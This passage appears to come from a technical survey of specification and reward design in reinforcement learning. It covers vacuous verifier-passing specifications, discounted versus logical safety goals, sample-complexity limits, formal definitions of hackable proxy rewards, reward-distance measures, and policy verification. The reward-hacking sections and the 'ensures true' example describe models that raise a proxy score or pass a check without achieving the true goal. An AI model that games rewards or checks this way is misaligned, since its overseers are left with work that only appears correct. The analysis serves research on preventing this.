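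The problem is worse when the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing programs, with feedback from the Dafny verifier. They measured the quality of the specifications separately because passing the verifier is not enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRL* that the specification "ensures true" passes for every program without describing what any of them does.

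Huang et al. call a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. The verifier checks only soundness. To estimate completeness, they run the program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and count how many the specification rejects.

One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only one of four wrong outputs. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it allows 100, and for the empty list it allows anything. If the specification also requires the result for a non-empty list to be in the list, it rejects three of the four. The remaining wrong output is for the empty list, so the specification still needs a clause for that boundary.

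On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% higher on completeness when it was rewarded for both completeness and verification than when it was trained on examples alone. But these tests compare the specification with the program, so if the program contains a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly gets the highest score.

### Staying safe forever

Another boundary arises when survival is probabilistic. If an agent survives each step with probability p, independently of earlier steps, it survives n steps with probability pⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any p below 1. The table compares pⁿ with the expected return when each safe step earns 1 point and γ = 0.99.

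| Survival per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Forever | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 0% | 99.0 |
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0% | 50.3 |

The discounted return barely changes between the first two rows, but the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. An agent that survives 9,999 steps in 10,000 therefore does no better on "always avoid the pit" than one that jumps in immediately.

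If an agent's goal is to maximize its chance of never failing, a minute difference in probability can change the best policy. Suppose a robot must choose between two sites. At site A, it survives each step with probability p. At site B, it has a 50% chance of failing immediately and is otherwise safe forever. If p is exactly 1, site A is better because the robot never fails there. If p is 0.999999, its chance of surviving forever at site A is zero, so site B is better. No practical measurement of p could settle which site to choose.

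Alur and colleagues say that discounted rewards are robust to small errors in the model of the environment, whereas safety specifications are not. In their example, the best policy for a very slightly inaccurate model has no chance of staying safe in the true environment.

### Translating logic into rewards

Most learning programs need rewards, so researchers have tried to translate logical goals into them. With 1 point per safe step, the expected returns at the two sites are

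site A: 1/(1 − γp)
site B: 0.5/(1 − γ)

Site A has the higher return whenever p exceeds 2 − 1/γ. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.9899, so for any p between 0.9899 and 1, the reward favours site A while the logical goal favours site B. Raising γ narrows this range but does not eliminate it for any γ below 1.

Alur and his co-authors prove that no discounted reward avoids the problem if the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Their theorem covers "eventually reach the goal", and they note that the proof adapts easily to "always stay safe". For any γ and any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which some policy with the highest return does not maximise the chance of reaching the goal.

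If the designer does know p, a large enough γ works. In the example, γ has to exceed 1/(2 − p), which is roughly 0.999999 when p = 0.999999. Translations from logic to discounted rewards generally come with a similar guarantee that they are correct once some parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on probabilities that the agent is supposed to be learning.

The translation in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) has the same limit. They found tasks where a 2014 method by other researchers, which rewarded good events and penalised bad ones, chose the wrong policy. They instead use an automaton that accepts a run if certain "accepting" transitions occur infinitely often. At each of these transitions, the run ends in success with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its chance of ending this way.

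A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to end in success. A run with only n accepting transitions ends in success with probability 1 − λⁿ, which should be small but may not be. With λ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, this probability is above 99.99%, so a robot that works for a thousand steps and then breaks down counts as an almost complete success. At the two sites, λ has the same effect as γ, with the same threshold. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore treats goals of this type as proxies for the logical goal.

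Scoring the average reward per step avoids the problem at the two sites. If p is below 1, site A eventually fails and its long-run average is 0, while site B averages 0.5. Alur et al. prove that average rewards can express both "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal".

Goals that must recur forever are harder. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is sure to succeed every tenth step with one that, with probability 0.5, succeeds at every step and otherwise never succeeds. The first is certain to succeed infinitely often, but its average reward is 0.1, while the second's expected average is 0.5. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward automaton that reads only event labels can rank such policies correctly in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024)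 later proved that an automaton can if it is tailored to the environment's states and actions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards for tasks that never end.

### How much experience is enough

Even with a correct translation, there may be no way to set an advance limit on how much experience an agent will need. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learning algorithm can guarantee that, with high probability, it will find a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

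Two environments illustrate the difficulty. In both, the agent can press one of two buttons, and usually nothing happens. With probability p, the right button takes it to the goal and the wrong button takes it to a dead end. The environments differ only in which button is right, so the agent can only guess until something happens.

After N presses, the chance that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is then wrong half the time. To keep the risk of choosing the wrong button below δ, the agent needs

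N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For a 10% risk, this is about 1,600 presses if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be even smaller, no fixed number of presses is enough.

Yang et al. prove that an LTL goal allows such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Avoid the pit for the next 1,000 steps" qualifies, but "always avoid the pit" and "eventually reach the goal" do not. Alur et al. independently prove a narrower version of this result. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

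The theorem concerns guarantees that cover every possible environment, so agents may still learn these goals in some environments. A designer who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001 can calculate how much experience is enough. Setting a deadline also works, and it removes the jump at p = 1 because the chance of surviving, say, 1,000 steps changes gradually with p. The agent then needs a clock, as it does whenever a task includes a deadline.

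### When raising a proxy cannot lower the true goal

Proofs can also compare one reward with another. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Proxies almost never meet this condition.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, with the returns below.

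| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Route 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Route 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Route 3 with probability 45%, otherwise route 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

The proxy ranks the three routes correctly, but it is still hackable. If the robot switches from the random mixture in the last row to route 2, the proxy return rises from 0.90 to 1 while the true return falls from 1.35 to 1.

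Skalse and his co-authors prove that, when the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result follows because expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If two linear scores increase in different directions, some small change to the counts raises one and lowers the other.

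The proof assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Potential-based bonuses are unhackable because they preserve the whole ranking of policies. Leaving out a term that matters usually makes a proxy hackable, even if the term is small. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are unhackable proxies with a different ranking. The robot's proxy would be one example of a safe simplification if mixtures were impossible, though it happens to rank the three pure routes identically.

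A hackable proxy does not have to cause harm. In the example, route 3 scores highest under both rewards, so a robot that finds the best policy under the proxy also does best under the true reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible improvement, but a designer may need one only for the policies that training is likely to produce.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

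Since exact agreement is so rare, it would help to know how far apart two rewards are. Comparing their numbers directly does not work, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based bonuses changes the numbers and not the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first puts each reward R into a standard form that cancels any such bonuses:

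C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, and defines the distance as

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and potential-based bonuses, and 1 for exact opposites. If we treat the robot's three routes as equally common actions in a single state, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.98 and the distance is about 0.09.

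The choice of transitions matters most at boundaries. In the corridor, raising the step penalty from 1 to 2 lowers the reward for every step by 1. The standard form cancels constants, so the EPIC distance is exactly 0 if the comparison covers only steps between cells. Yet this change makes the agent at cell 2 walk into the pit. The distance is nonzero only if the comparison includes the absorbing state, where both rewards stay at zero.

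*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of measures that also account for the environment's transition probabilities. A STARC measure puts each reward into a standard form, scales it to a fixed size, and then computes the distance between the results. The first two steps together remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies.

The transition probabilities matter because two rewards might have similar large, varied values for transitions that never occur and completely different values for those that do. The EPIC distance could then be close to 0 for rewards that favour opposite behaviour. Skalse, Farnik and their co-authors prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the return an agent can lose, in the worst case, by increasing its return under one reward when the other is the true one. But the designer needs to know the transition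 probabilities to compute a STARC distance, and both EPIC and STARC require the true reward, so they are most useful for testing methods on tasks where that reward is known.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Sometimes the true goal cannot be written as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

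Suppose a robot walks through two rooms and turns left or right in each. It may choose either direction, as long as it turns the same way both times. Write a(L) and a(R) for the rewards in the first room, and b(L) and b(R) for those in the second, including any discount. The returns then satisfy

[a(L) + b(L)] + [a(R) + b(R)] = [a(L) + b(R)] + [a(R) + b(L)]

The left side is the total for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

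This assumes that the robot's state in the second room contains no record of its first turn. A reward automaton solves the problem by recording that turn and giving 1 point if the second one matches. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Abel and his co-authors also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. A designer can use them to check whether adjusting the reward values further could work.

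### A proven policy and the right specification

Once an agent has learned a policy, a designer may want to prove that the policy meets its specification. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole runs. A proof about a single decision might show that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor reading within a given error. Existing tools can often produce such proofs, although the difficulty can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

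A proof that each step is acceptable does not rule out a series of steps that ends in a collision. A proof about whole runs rules this out, but it requires a model of the environment as well as the policy. To keep the calculation manageable, many methods track a region slightly larger than the set of states the robot can reach. The excess grows with each step, so over a long run the method may be unable to confirm that a safe policy is safe.

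Neither kind of proof shows that the specification is what the designer wanted. In the corridor with c = 2, one could prove that no policy from cell 2 has a higher return than walking into the pit. The proof would be correct, and useful to a designer who didn't expect that result, but it would not make walking into the pit a good outcome.

The same limit applies to programs that improve specifications automatically. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which rewrites a specification when an agent fails to learn from it. In one example, an agent has to pass through a middle region that contains a trap, and AutoSpec removes the trap from the region. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the new one can still allow behavior that the old one allowed by mistake. AutoSpec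 keeps a change only if an agent then succeeds often enough, which rules out specifications that no run satisfies and that would otherwise qualify.

To find out whether a specification is right, the designer has to compare it with examples of what they want. The good and bad episodes they score by hand to test a reward can also test a formula. A model checker can supply runs that nobody thought of. For example, a search for any run that satisfies "always avoid the pit" might return one in which the agent paces between cells 2 and 3 forever, and the designer would see that the formula never mentions the goal.
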